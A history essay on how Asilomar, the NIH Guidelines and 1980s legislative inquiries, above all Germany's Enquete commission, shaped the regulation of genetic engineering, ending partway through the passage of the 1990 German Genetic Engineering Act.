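# What Became of the 1980s Legislative Inquiries into Genetic Engineering, and What They Suggest for AI

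## Recombinant DNA and the inquiries it prompted

Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's genes in the laboratory. In the 1970s and 1980s, governments were concerned with one form of it, recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, usually to put a gene from one organism into another. Two laboratories in California made the technique easy in 1973, and within a year leading biologists were asking their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, then wrote safety rules for laboratories. In the 1980s, as the technique came closer to use in factories, fields and hospitals, parliaments and official advisory bodies in Europe and the United States opened inquiries, meaning time-limited investigations that end in a report. Some of their recommendations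 became law, a few for reasons that had little to do with the inquiry, but many did not.

### How a gene gets into a bacterium

DNA has two long strands, each carrying a sequence of four chemical letters: A, T, G and C. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a G faces a C. A gene is a stretch of this sequence that a cell uses as instructions for making a product, usually a protein. Almost all living things use the same chemistry, so a bacterium can in principle make a protein from a frog or human gene.

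To move a gene, a biologist first has to cut it out. Biologists do this with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to chop up the DNA of invading viruses. Each enzyme cuts only at a particular short sequence. EcoRI, the enzyme used in the first gene-cloning experiments, recognises GAATTC and cuts each strand between the G and the A. The two cuts are staggered, so each piece of DNA ends in a short single-stranded tail. These "sticky" tails pair with the tail on any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it came from. Another enzyme, DNA ligase, seals the joint.

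The gene also needs a carrier, usually a plasmid, which is a small ring of DNA that many bacteria keep apart from their main chromosome and copy independently. The biologist opens the ring with the restriction enzyme, lets the foreign gene stick into the gap, seals the ring and mixes it with bacteria treated with calcium so that they can take up DNA. Only a few cells do, so the plasmid also carries an antibiotic-resistance gene, and a dose of that antibiotic kills the cells without the plasmid. In *DNA cloning*, Cohen (2013) recalls how he and Herbert Boyer combined these steps in 1973, and remarks that almost any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could follow the procedure.

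One use of the method is to make insulin. Diabetics in the United States had depended on insulin from the pancreases of more than 80 million cows and pigs a year, according to *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, a federal advisory body on medical ethics. A bacterium with the human insulin gene in its plasmid makes human insulin, and it can have more than a billion descendants in 15 hours.

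### The fear of 1974

The same rapid multiplication worried some of the researchers. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice and hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, recounts that the cancer researcher Robert Pollack objected that a virus gene might reach the human population this way, and that Berg was indignant but dropped that step. After 1973 such experiments required much less skill. Scientists repeatedly called Berg to ask for his materials, and he said they had not thought about the hazards at all.

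In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues described in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* how harm might spread. *E. coli* can settle in the intestine and exchange genetic material with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a gene put into a laboratory strain might spread through people, animals and plants. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and linking the DNA of animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Compliance was voluntary, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies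 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, though many protested.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference* that the agenda explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. That left the question of containment, or how to keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory.

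Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most of the research should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They proposed four levels of containment, from minimal to high. These included physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and air locks, but they put more weight on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weakened to survive or spread outside the laboratory. They said a few experiments should still not be done, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products. They expected to revise these recommendations. Many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected, they wrote, but large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might later cause serious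 problems.

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers present, doubted that the participants were the right people to decide. He told them that weighing risk against benefit "is a social decision". He later ran the staff of the President's Commission.

### The NIH Guidelines

The NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee turned the Asilomar statement into detailed rules, which the NIH issued in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that every permitted experiment with *E. coli*, the host in most of the early research, had two containment levels, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

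The grades for the room ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added safety equipment and restrictions on access, and P3 laboratories had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 was an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs. The grades for the organism ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 combined K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with a plasmid that cannot transfer itself to other bacteria. K-12 does not normally establish itself in the human gut. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid until a marker gene survived outside the laboratory at a rate of no more than one in a hundred million. EK3 required the same weakness, confirmed by animal tests.

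Under the Guidelines, a biologist who cut up the whole DNA of a bird and inserted the fragments into *E. coli* at random, a so-called shotgun experiment, had to work at P3 and EK2. If she first isolated one fragment, purified it to 99 per cent and showed that it held no harmful genes, she could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1. The bird was equally dangerous in both experiments, but the Guidelines required stricter containment when the biologist knew less about the DNA she was handling.

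The NIH Guidelines were not law, and at first they bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grantees, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported, and companies followed them voluntarily. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, thought they needed revision within six months. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drafted them had especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the required containment for others. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) says the Guidelines are still the backbone of American biosafety oversight.

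### Why the question returned in the 1980s

By 1982 the original fear had mostly subsided. The President's Commission found no case of physical injury from an organism made by gene splicing, and most molecular biologists now thought the early worries were exaggerated. But the Guidelines dealt with accidents in research laboratories, and people were now planning to use gene splicing elsewhere.

Industrial use came first, with British and American regulators approving insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. Drug factories grow bacteria in far larger volumes than research labs do. Companies that took no federal grants had no legal duty to follow the Guidelines. They also had a reason to avoid submitting anything to the NIH, which, as Fredrickson admitted, had only a limited ability to protect their trade secrets.

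Deliberate release of engineered organisms into the open environment was a harder problem. The 1976 Guidelines prohibited it for the time being, although Singer noted that someone would eventually have to release such organisms to test and use them. Containment depended on bacteria that die when they escape, but a microbe meant to work in a field or on an oil slick has to survive there. Regulators therefore had to predict what it would do outside instead of assessing how well it was contained, and hardly anyone had the data to do so.

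The possible use of genetic engineering on humans was another concern. In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium altered to break down oil. Its inventor had combined natural plasmids and had not used recombinant DNA, but this made little difference to the public reaction. Within days the leaders of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic associations wrote to President Carter that no part of government was adequately controlling genetic engineering, and the President's Commission took up the subject. During the Commission's work, researchers corrected a genetic defect in fruit flies and got inserted genes to function in successive generations of mammals. The Commission saw little new in treating a patient's own body cells, which it compared with other experimental therapies. It wanted especially close scrutiny of germline modification, a genetic change to eggs, sperm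 or early embryos that descendants can inherit.

The scientists who had drawn up the containment levels had no special standing to settle these matters, which were not about laboratory technique. Elected bodies and their advisers took up the questions. The table lists the main inquiries and the law or policy that followed on the same subject, whether or not the inquiry caused it.

| Country or organisation | Body | Year of report | Subject | Legal outcome |
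|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President's Commission | 1982 | Gene splicing in humans | No statute |
| United States | House Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight | 1984 | Deliberate release | No new statute; Coordinated Framework, 1986 |
| Germany | Enquete commission of the Bundestag | 1987 | Genetic engineering as a whole | Genetic Engineering Act, 1990 |
| Germany | Benda commission | 1985 | Test-tube fertilisation, gene therapy | Embryo Protection Act, 1990 |
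| Denmark | Interior ministry committee | 1985 | Safety of genetic engineering | Environment and Gene Technology Act, 1986 |
| Britain | Warnock committee | 1984 | Fertility treatment, embryo research | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1990 |
| Britain | Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | 1989 | Deliberate release | Environmental Protection Act, 1990 |
| European Community | European Parliament committees | 1987 and 1989 | Biotechnology and its ethics | Two directives, 1990 |
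| Council of Europe | Parliamentary Assembly | 1982 | Inherited changes in humans | Non-binding recommendation, 1982 |

An Enquete commission is a study commission in which members of the German parliament and outside experts both vote. In the United States, Congress had considered several bills on recombinant DNA since 1977 but had passed none when the Coordinated Framework divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies and statutes.

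### Five outcomes, and the problem of cause

The table pairs reports with laws, which is too coarse for judging what an inquiry achieved. A single report may hold dozens of recommendations, and they rarely share a fate. Each one can end in any of five ways:

- Enacted because of the inquiry. A legislature adopted the measure and, on the evidence, would not have done so at that time or in that form without the report.
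- Enacted for another reason. The law contains what the inquiry recommended, but something else, such as a court ruling or an obligation under European law, would have produced it anyway.
- Absorbed into guidelines. A funding body or agency wrote the recommendation into rules without statutory force. Such rules can still bite, because a researcher who breaks them may lose a grant, and the agency can relax them without a vote in parliament.
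- Ignored. The President's Commission wanted the committee overseeing gene splicing to be independent of funders such as the NIH. It stayed at the NIH.
- Enacted and later reversed. A legislature adopted the measure, then repealed it or amended it until little remained.

It is hard to judge whether a law came about because of an inquiry or only after it. Similar content is weak evidence, since the same worry and the same circle of experts may have produced both the report and the law. According to Singer, for example, Britain developed its early laboratory guidelines independently, and they turned out much like the American ones. Somebody who had only the two texts and their dates could easily take one for a copy of the other. An inquiry may also recommend what a ministry is already drafting, which makes the recommendation closer to a forecast. And some recommendations, such as more research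 on risk or better public information, are so general that almost any later law would seem to fulfil them.

The proper test of an inquiry's effect is what would have happened if it had never reported. Nobody can observe that, but some kinds of evidence bear on it. One is detail that a later law took from an earlier document. For example, the ordinance Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 1977 to regulate recombinant DNA research incorporated the NIH Guidelines by reference, so there is no doubt where that content came from. Other evidence includes what officials had planned before the report appeared, whether some other pressure was strong enough by itself to produce the same result, and what similar countries did without an inquiry.

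The test gives a mixed result for Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines. The conference's four levels of physical containment, use of weakened bacteria and ten-litre limit all reappear in the Guidelines, which is strong evidence that it shaped them. Local politics hastened their publication but did not determine their content. Fredrickson writes that the NIH published them in June 1976, without waiting for the environmental impact statement that federal law arguably required, because scientists' commitment to the Asilomar agreements was weakening and several communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

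Participants' own accounts of an inquiry's influence need to be read with care. The President's Commission observed that federal agencies had become more attentive to genetic engineering between 1980 and 1982, "possibly because of the Commission's attention". It was right to hedge, because the agencies had also seen the first engineered drug come to market in those two years. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992) records that in October 1989 the German parliament told the government to report on how it had carried out the resolution on the Enquete commission's findings, and that the government did so in December 1990. Official follow-up of this kind can show that a measure matches a recommendation, but not whether the measure would have come anyway. Grace makes the same distinction when she assesses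 Asilomar. Where the evidence doesn't settle the question, it is safer to conclude that an inquiry shaped the wording of a law than that it caused the law to be passed.

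## How the German commission was composed and what it recommended

Since 1969, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, have been able to require it to appoint an Enquete commission. This lets an opposition open an inquiry that the government does not want. In the spring of 1984, two opposition parties each asked for a commission on genetic engineering. The governing parties also supported the one that was appointed, but its question was narrower than those the opposition had proposed.

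### Two motions and a compromise

The Greens, who were new to parliament, wanted the commission to draw up measures for stopping genetic engineering experiments, and a "positive list" of experiments that the authorities might allow as exceptions and could forbid again later. The Social Democrats (SPD) wanted it to assess the technology's opportunities and risks from ecological, economic, legal, social and safety points of view. The main difference was that the Green plan would have required biologists to justify going ahead with an experiment, while the SPD plan would have required parliament to justify preventing one.

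The Greens held too few seats to reach a quarter by themselves. The SPD had enough, but negotiated with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the larger governing party. *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik* (Bernhard Gill, 1991) explains this as an attempt to give later reform proposals a better chance. Gill is a severe critic of the commission, and his account draws on its confidential minutes.

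Most of the SPD's text survived the negotiations. Hanna Neumeister of the CDU objected that the title mentioned only the social consequences of genetic engineering, and the parties settled on "Chancen und Risiken der Gentechnologie" (opportunities and risks of genetic engineering). The governing parties added the task of proposing ways to promote research for "sensible" applications. They also tied the inquiry to applications already in sight, above all in health, food, raw materials, energy and environmental protection. Gill points out that these areas don't include biological weapons, and that the short time horizon discouraged any thought about where the technology as a whole might lead. The research committee, which prepared the final text, voted down both the Greens' proposed halt and the positive list.

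The commission could still reject particular uses of genetic engineering, and Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, the SPD deputy who became its chairman, told parliament that it might rule out one or more as impossible to control. But the mandate gave it little reason to ask whether Germany needed genetic engineering for a given purpose, or whether research should wait until people understood the consequences better.

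In the Bundestag debate of 29 June 1984 that set up the commission, the speakers expected different things from it. Catenhusen wanted parliament to act early, even on poor information, because it could no longer influence a technology once it was mature and companies were selling it widely. Neumeister thought politicians had to make new technology acceptable to the public. She said that where a technology was too complicated for citizens to judge its usefulness, trust had to make up for what they could not understand. Erika Hickel of the Greens suspected that the other parties were appointing a commission to look busy while changing nothing.

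### Seventeen members behind closed doors

Nine of the seventeen members were deputies: four from the CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, one from the liberal FDP, which governed with the CDU/CSU, and one Green. The parties chose the eight outside experts by agreement, not in proportion to their seats. Five were scholars: the genetic engineer Winnacker, the physician Nass-Henning, the medical lawyer Deutsch, the Catholic theologian Reiter and the philosopher of science Wolfgang van den Daele. The other three came from the chemical workers' union, the pharmaceutical industry and the Federal Medical Association. None of the eight was an ecologist, although Catenhusen had said that his party considered limits most urgent in two areas, deliberate release and the use of genetic engineering on humans.

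According to Gill, the other parties ignored the Greens' wishes entirely when choosing the experts, and in return gave the Greens more say over the staff. The commission had nine full-time staff, but the scientists among them could speak in meetings only when a member asked them a question. Partway through, the Greens also lost their most expert deputy, Hickel, a professor, who had to give up her seat to Heidemarie Dann because the party rotated its seats in parliament.

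Between 14 August 1984 and 19 December 1986 the commission met 55 times, and its working groups met another 46 times. It held 18 hearings or briefings with outside specialists and ordered four expert opinions. Over the Green member's objection, it agreed to keep its meetings and most of its hearings closed and its minutes confidential. The stated purpose was to protect the members' independence from outside pressure. This was somewhat at odds with Catenhusen's June 1984 appeal to churches, unions and scientists to contribute statements and critical questions. Critics held their own discussion in public. *Die ungeklärten Gefahrenpotentiale der Gentechnologie* (Schmidt 2022) describes a symposium on the unresolved dangers of genetic engineering, which institutions close to the environmental movement organised in Heidelberg in March 1986.

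The choice of witnesses narrowed the discussion further. Van den Daele recalled in 1987 that for a while the commission turned down every expert who recognisably belonged to the left or the alternative movement. He added that the critics who were heard anyway did not broaden the discussion much, because hardly anyone had researched the technology's social, economic and cultural effects. Witnesses could not make up for that in the few weeks they had to prepare for a hearing.

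The commission divided its subject into six fields: health, food, raw materials and energy, the environment, the analysis of human genes, and their alteration. Groups of three or four members each took one field and worked through a common set of questions, which the commission had deliberately worded to imply no judgement. It postponed its judgements to the second half of 1986, the last fifth of its time.

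By then the staff had written most of the factual chapters, and the members' conclusions did not always fit them. On livestock, the staff reported that a large increase in one trait, for example through gene transfer, comes at the expense of the animal's general health. The livestock working group then recommended that the commission raise no objection to genetic methods in animal production. At that point the group consisted of two CDU deputies and Winnacker, because its fourth member, Nass-Henning, had died. The Bundestag (1987) published the report as a 405-page book with a summary of the recommendations at the front and the factual chapters far behind it, so a reader in a hurry would have missed the contradiction.

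### What the commission recommended

The commission presented its report on 19 January 1987. Its central demand was that parliament pass a law setting binding safety rules for genetic research facilities and the corresponding production plants, to protect people, animals and the environment. *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1990), a Social Democratic motion in the Bundestag, later quoted this demand. At the time of the report, Germany had safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, written by an expert body called the Central Commission for Biological Safety, but no statute that made them generally binding. The proposed law would have bound every company, unlike the NIH Guidelines.

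The commission's recommendations on deliberate release differed by type of organism, as the Bundestag's health committee noted when it discussed the report in November 1988. The commission proposed a five-year moratorium on releasing engineered microorganisms. Dede Williams, in *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning*, called this a "total ban", which makes it sound more permanent than it was. The moratorium was only a recommendation, and the government could still act before parliament reached a decision. In August 1987 the Greens therefore proposed an immediate halt to releases, at least until parliament had dealt with the report (*Sofortiges Moratorium für die Freisetzung genetisch veränderter Organismen in die Umwelt*).

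A majority of the commission rejected modifying the human germline to cure disease. One reason, according to press reports from January 1987 that the magazine Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst collected in *1987*, was that the technique would probably fail often, and the failures would be human beings. The commission wanted ethics committees to oversee treatments that intervene directly in the human body. It also warned that society's hard-won tolerance of disabled people could fade again, but according to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, it proposed no legislation in response.

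The commission also recommended support for genetic engineering research, a task the governing parties had added to its mandate. It wanted research on safety as well, and set out in some detail what that research should cover. In July 1987 the research ministry published its own plan for the subject. Members of the Bundestag complained in a question to the government that the plan named only five brief measures, while the commission's recommendations were far more extensive. The government replied that its plan was comprehensive enough and that it would consider the commission's points when it invited researchers to apply for funding.

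Gill counts 150 recommendations in the report, but the federal government told the Bundestag that there were almost 200. Neither explains the figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that some recommendations have several parts, which can be counted separately or together. Gill also gives a figure of about 200 for the "sub-points" of the 1989 resolution in which parliament responded to the report. The choice of count affects any estimate of what share of the recommendations the government carried out, because a recommendation with four parts counts as four in one method and as one in the other.

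### How the members agreed on the release moratorium

The moratorium grew out of a much broader question about what genetic engineering meant for evolution. Reiter, the theologian, proposed that the commission order a study of this question, and it invited the biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker to speak on the subject. He argued that the greatest danger would come from the technology's success. Engineered organisms would be better than natural ones by some human standard, so people would spread them widely, and genetic diversity in farmed landscapes would fall sharply. If the technology went into commercial use worldwide, isolated habitats would disappear too. Living things would then have much less genetic variation to draw on when a new disease appeared or the environment changed.

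Van den Daele asked whether any of this could predict the result of an experiment. Weizsäcker had compared the first release of an engineered organism to crossing the Rubicon, and he had to admit that he had no hard data behind the metaphor. Winnacker replied that humanity had already crossed the Rubicon by accepting agriculture. Van den Daele, Catenhusen and Walter, the trade unionist, then proposed not to order another study from Weizsäcker, on the grounds that he had missed the topic.

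The members could not agree on anyone else to write the study, so they sent ten scientists a list of questions that dealt only with the biological hazards of release. Nearly all the ecologists among them advised caution. They pointed out that biologists can hardly predict what happens when people introduce an ordinary foreign species, and that such introductions had caused serious problems. After this, the supporters of genetic engineering on the commission gave up some of their original positions and accepted the five-year moratorium. Hohlfeld, who worked in the secretariat, later called it a learning process.

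So the ecologists had a considerable effect on the report even though none of them sat on the commission. The commission reached its recommendation by replacing a question it could not settle with one on which specialists largely agreed. In doing so, it lost sight of Weizsäcker's own worry that successful organisms would spread through agriculture over decades. A five-year halt to the release of microbes did not address engineered crops or livestock.

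### What the report left out

The Greens also wanted the commission to study alternatives to genetic engineering. An earlier Enquete commission on nuclear power had set a precedent by laying out four possible energy futures for the country. The commission agreed half-heartedly, over the FDP member's resistance, but then rejected each concrete proposal. When the Greens asked for a comparison of industrial and organic farming, Voigt, a CDU deputy, answered that alternatives deserved attention only where genetic engineering carried visibly high risks. The majority saw no such risks in farming and postponed the matter. In the end, the commission recommended that the government study how well organic farming performs. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute in Freiburg, complained that the commission had ignored alternatives and wasted the chance for an open debate before the technology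 arrived.

Van den Daele reasonably objected to copying the nuclear commission. Nuclear power stations only produce electricity, and one can list the other ways to produce it. Genetic engineering has uses in many fields, and nobody could foresee them all, so a comparison could only cover examples. This is a good argument against a complete set of scenarios, but it does not explain why the commission refused to examine farming, which would have been one such example.

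The commission also gave little attention to ethics towards animals. At an early meeting, the members discussed how to respond to the growing public demand for ethics without deciding for or against any particular values. Reiter raised animals' capacity to suffer, but Gill found no trace of this in the final report. The ethics committees the commission proposed were to deal only with human beings.

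CDU members tried from the start to keep biological weapons off the agenda. They did not entirely succeed, but the report covers the subject briefly and mainly blames the well-known weaknesses of international arms control. Gill thinks this missed the new problem that an outsider could hardly tell civilian from military research, or defensive from offensive projects. The defence ministry had told the commission much the same thing, writing that it was impossible to say at what point a peaceful purpose no longer justified the work. The report also gives little space to jobs and the effects on poor countries.

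At the second-to-last meeting, Dann presented a dissenting opinion from the Greens that contradicted the majority on every essential point. She wrote that people must not treat animals and plants as construction kits whose genes they could combine and switch on as production required. The Greens rejected patents on engineered organisms as the privatisation of nature, and suggested that substances from unmodified plants could replace some toxic products. Most of the other members were indignant, because they had made concessions to the Greens during the work and had expected them to support the result. The SPD members signed the main report but attached their own statement on research policy.

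### Whether the consensus was worth its price

Van den Daele defended the report in 1987 as practical politics. He wrote that the commission had aimed at concrete legislation, not at moral and political enlightenment. It had avoided deeper analysis that might have broken the consensus, because proposals with joint support had the best chance of getting through parliament. He accepted that such a report would not mobilise anyone or start an argument.

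Van den Daele reported that members regularly struck from the drafts any concrete examples of environmental scandals or of misconduct by doctors, genetic counsellors or employers. They argued that the examples were not representative and that everyone agreed such things were intolerable anyway. The commission also took the existing constitution and a utilitarian view of science for granted. Van den Daele listed questions it had settled only by implication, including whether it is right to treat life as a material like plastic.

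Gill argues that this left the report with little substance. The members, he says, agreed mainly on a way of thinking. They considered only immediate consequences that could be tested technically, and they left it to critics to prove that a danger existed. The result, in his view, was a mass of separate proposals with no central instrument for controlling the technology, and many of them would be out of date before parliament could pass them. He grants that the report was a great success with the public. Almost every article on genetic engineering mentioned it, and the Bundestag later listed the commission among those that had made the institution well known. But Gill thinks this success was part of the damage, because it gave people the impression that somebody had dealt with all the objections.

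"Emptied" is too strong. The members from industry, science and the governing parties had accepted binding safety law and a halt to some releases, neither of which their own side wanted. The chemical industry's association and the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of academic research, attacked both proposals as soon as the report was out. They would hardly have attacked a harmless report. The distribution of seats in the Bundestag also supported van den Daele's argument. The governing parties held a majority, so a report backed only by the opposition had little chance of becoming law.

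His argument is weaker on how much the consensus mattered outside the commission. An Enquete commission cannot introduce a bill, and parliament may ignore its advice. An early sign of this was the dispute over the existing guidelines on laboratory safety, a subject at the centre of the commission's work. In February 1985, when the commission was only six months into its work, the research minister told the press that the government intended to change the guidelines. A Green motion that June, *Richtlinien der Zentralen Kommission für biologische Sicherheit zum Schutz vor Gefahren* (1985), asked parliament to stop him. In January 1986, the *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1986) called on the government not to relax the guidelines until the commission had finished and parliament had debated its results. The minister refused to wait or to give the commission a say. In November 1986 the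 research committee rejected the Green motion without discussion, and only the Greens voted against the rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1986).

The agreement among the members did not last long. When the Bundestag first debated the report, the CDU deputy Seesing, who had sat on the commission, said that several points would probably be controversial again: the assessment of safety risks, the proposal to put the guidelines into law, and the suggestion that scientists should leave some research undone. His side had made concessions on these points to reach consensus. The parliamentary committees later adopted most of the other recommendations almost word for word, but disagreed with the commission on the release of genetically engineered organisms. Joint support seems to have helped, but mostly with proposals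 that few people opposed.

Gill is more convincing about the subjects that the commission declined to study. A comparison of organic and industrial farming, or a proper chapter on biological weapons, would not have committed any party to a law. The members could have disagreed about the implications of such work and still signed the same proposals on laboratory safety.

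## How a court ruling and industry pressure produced the German law of 1990

The commission's central proposal was a law with binding safety rules for laboratories and factories. The chemical industry and the German Research Foundation opposed it, and according to Gill the government and the governing parties did too at first. The same government later drafted the Genetic Engineering Act, which came into force on 1 July 1990, three and a half years after the report. By then industry wanted a law, because a change in emissions law and a court ruling had left it worse off without one.

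### Thirteen committees

The Bundestag first debated the report late at night, with ten minutes for each party. Kohn, an FDP deputy who had worked on the commission, called this regrettable, and the SPD applauded him. Catenhusen, the former chairman, remarked that parliament seemed to like discussing the future as late and as briefly as possible. He took some comfort in knowing that 13 committees, and so most of his colleagues, would now have to deal with the recommendations. The committees did not finish until October 1989. Gill partly blames the commission, whose 150 recommendations looked to him more like a filibuster than a determined attempt to get something passed.

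In May 1986, eight months before the commission reported, the cabinet instructed the health ministry to examine whether the state could immediately require gene laboratories to have a licence, and whether Germany needed further legislation in light of the commission's results. These instructions appear in the federal government's report to parliament on possible laws, *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (Bundesregierung, 1989).

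The lawyer Hart explained in *Rechtspolitik und Gentechnologie* that the federal safety guidelines bound only federally funded researchers. Companies had promised to follow them, but in many areas no authority could enforce the promise. People who were harmed could sue afterwards, though they might struggle to prove what had caused the harm and who was at fault.

Hart saw a deeper problem with deliberate release. The Federal Health Office had to rule on each application, although hardly anyone knew how engineered organisms behaved outdoors. In practice, a ruling on one experiment would also decide whether citizens had to accept an unknown risk, and Hart thought the constitution reserved that decision for parliament. The first case, already waiting, came from Max Planck researchers in Cologne, who had put a maize gene for flower colour into white petunias. They wanted to grow the plants outdoors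 to look for "jumping genes", pieces of DNA that change position. If one landed in the colour gene, the flower would be speckled. The researchers expected this in about one case in 10,000, so they needed a field rather than a greenhouse.

### Factories come under emissions law

The first binding licensing rule for companies came through the federal emissions law, which requires permits for many industrial plants. On 19 May 1988 the federal government extended this requirement to commercial plants that work with engineered microbes or cell cultures. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments vote on federal legislation, had proposed this as an urgent stopgap and asked for a comprehensive law on genetic engineering that could replace it. From 1 September 1988, companies had to apply to the state authorities and go through a public hearing, however small the risk. Plants used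 only for research remained exempt.

Accounts differ on whose idea this was. Gill credits the state of Hesse, which was looking for legal grounds to approve insulin production at Hoechst, a chemical company in Frankfurt. *Lernende Politik* (Bandelow 1999), which draws on interviews with participants, credits the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, who made the proposal in 1987. Both may be right, since the measure needed support in the Bundesrat and the cabinet.

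The hearings changed industry's position. Gill reports that neither the authorities nor the companies knew much about the subject and that members of the public filed many objections, so for a while no plant could get a permit. Industry then suddenly called for a separate statute. Bandelow adds that companies also wanted one because they expected strict treatment from the Federal Environment Agency, which had gained a leading role through the change. A separate statute would put the health ministry in charge, and its Federal Health Office had close contacts with industry.

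The government's bill of July 1989 justified these hopes. It required public hearings only for deliberate releases and for production plants in the two highest of four risk classes, so nearly all applicants would have avoided them. The Federation of German Industries and the chemical workers' union welcomed it. Environmental groups and the trade union federation thought the government wanted to end the public debate.

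### The ministry's case for a separate statute

The health ministry had finished its examination by the end of November 1988, when the cabinet accepted its advice to draft a comprehensive law. Parliament received the ministry's paper in January 1989. In it, the federal government conceded that industry's voluntary commitment was useful for a transitional period but could not replace enforceable controls that applied to everyone and took effect before work began. The European Community was also preparing rules that Germany would have to adopt through binding law rather than guidelines.

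The ministry advised against the simple laboratory licensing law that the cabinet had first considered. A general laboratory licence could not guarantee the safety of a risky experiment. That required classifying the experiment by risk and matching the precautions to it. The ministry also doubted that parliament would pass such a narrow bill, because the commission had asked for much more.

The commission had wanted to put the rules into the Federal Epidemics Act and rename it as a law on biological safety. The ministry objected that the Act's only purpose was to prevent and fight diseases that people can catch. It also feared that the public would associate genetic engineering with AIDS and reject it for no good reason.

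Germany had revised its safety guidelines four times since 1978, so the ministry wanted to put most technical detail in ordinances, which were easier to change than the statute. It also wanted the power to exempt areas of genetic engineering that turned out to be harmless, or to extend the rules to other techniques with similar risks, without going back to parliament each time.

### Parliament drops the moratorium

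In October 1989 the Bundestag finally passed its resolution on the commission's report, with the votes of the governing parties. The resolution adopted most of the commission's recommendations, including a statutory basis for the safety rules, research funding with conditions on what it should achieve, stricter safety requirements in certain areas, and data protection. The governing parties added further measures to promote genetic engineering.

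They did not accept the five-year moratorium on releasing engineered microorganisms. The health ministry's paper had already proposed that the authorities allow a release if a review of the individual case permitted a reliable forecast that it would cause no unacceptable danger. The SPD answered with its own motion, which kept the moratorium and called for an unambiguous ban on research into biological weapons.

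Gill suspects that industry and researchers fought the moratorium mainly because they resented parliament's interference. When he wrote in 1991, its five years were almost over and he saw no sign that it had caused trouble. This is weak evidence about motives, because it might only mean that few people in Germany had a microbe ready for release. The moratorium also would not have stopped the Cologne petunia experiment, which Catenhusen himself considered harmless, because it covered microbes and not plants.

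A German moratorium might also have faced legal difficulties. The European directive on deliberate release, adopted in April 1990, let member states depart from the common rules only within narrow limits. But the Bundestag voted before the directive was adopted, when it was still free to decide on a moratorium itself.

### The Hoechst ruling

Hoechst planned to use engineered bacteria to make human insulin, a product that regulators abroad had approved years before. Local residents challenged the permits the company had obtained under the emissions law. On 6 November 1989, in urgent proceedings, the Hesse Administrative Court temporarily stopped the construction and operation of the plant.

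The judges held that any work with engineered organisms carries risks that nobody can fully assess, and that a production plant therefore affects the neighbours' constitutional right to physical integrity. Hoechst could appeal to its own constitutional freedoms of research, occupation and trade, but the court gave the neighbours' right priority until the legislature expressly permitted the use of genetic engineering. Neither the emissions law nor any other statute gave that permission, so no authority could validly license a genetic engineering plant, whatever precautions the company took.

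The court's ruling came close to the ban with exceptions that the Greens had proposed in 1984. But the court did not object to the technology itself, and an ordinary act of parliament was enough to satisfy it.

The government called the basis of the ruling misleading and its conclusions untenable. Most legal scholars also disagreed with the court, because they thought the authorities could weigh the competing rights under existing law, at least for a transitional period. The decision formally bound only the parties to the case. But according to an account of the new law in the collection by Müller-Neumann, Langenbucher and colleagues (1991), there was fear that it would in practice halt genetic engineering in German research as well as industry. As a result, demand for a quick statute grew.

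### From bill to law in ten months

The bill was already before parliament. The cabinet had approved it on 12 July 1989 and sent it to the Bundesrat in August, where eight committees proposed more than 250 amendments on 349 pages, a record in the chamber's forty years. SPD-led states had a majority in the committees but not in the full chamber. The full chamber put the amendments aside and agreed on a few main demands.

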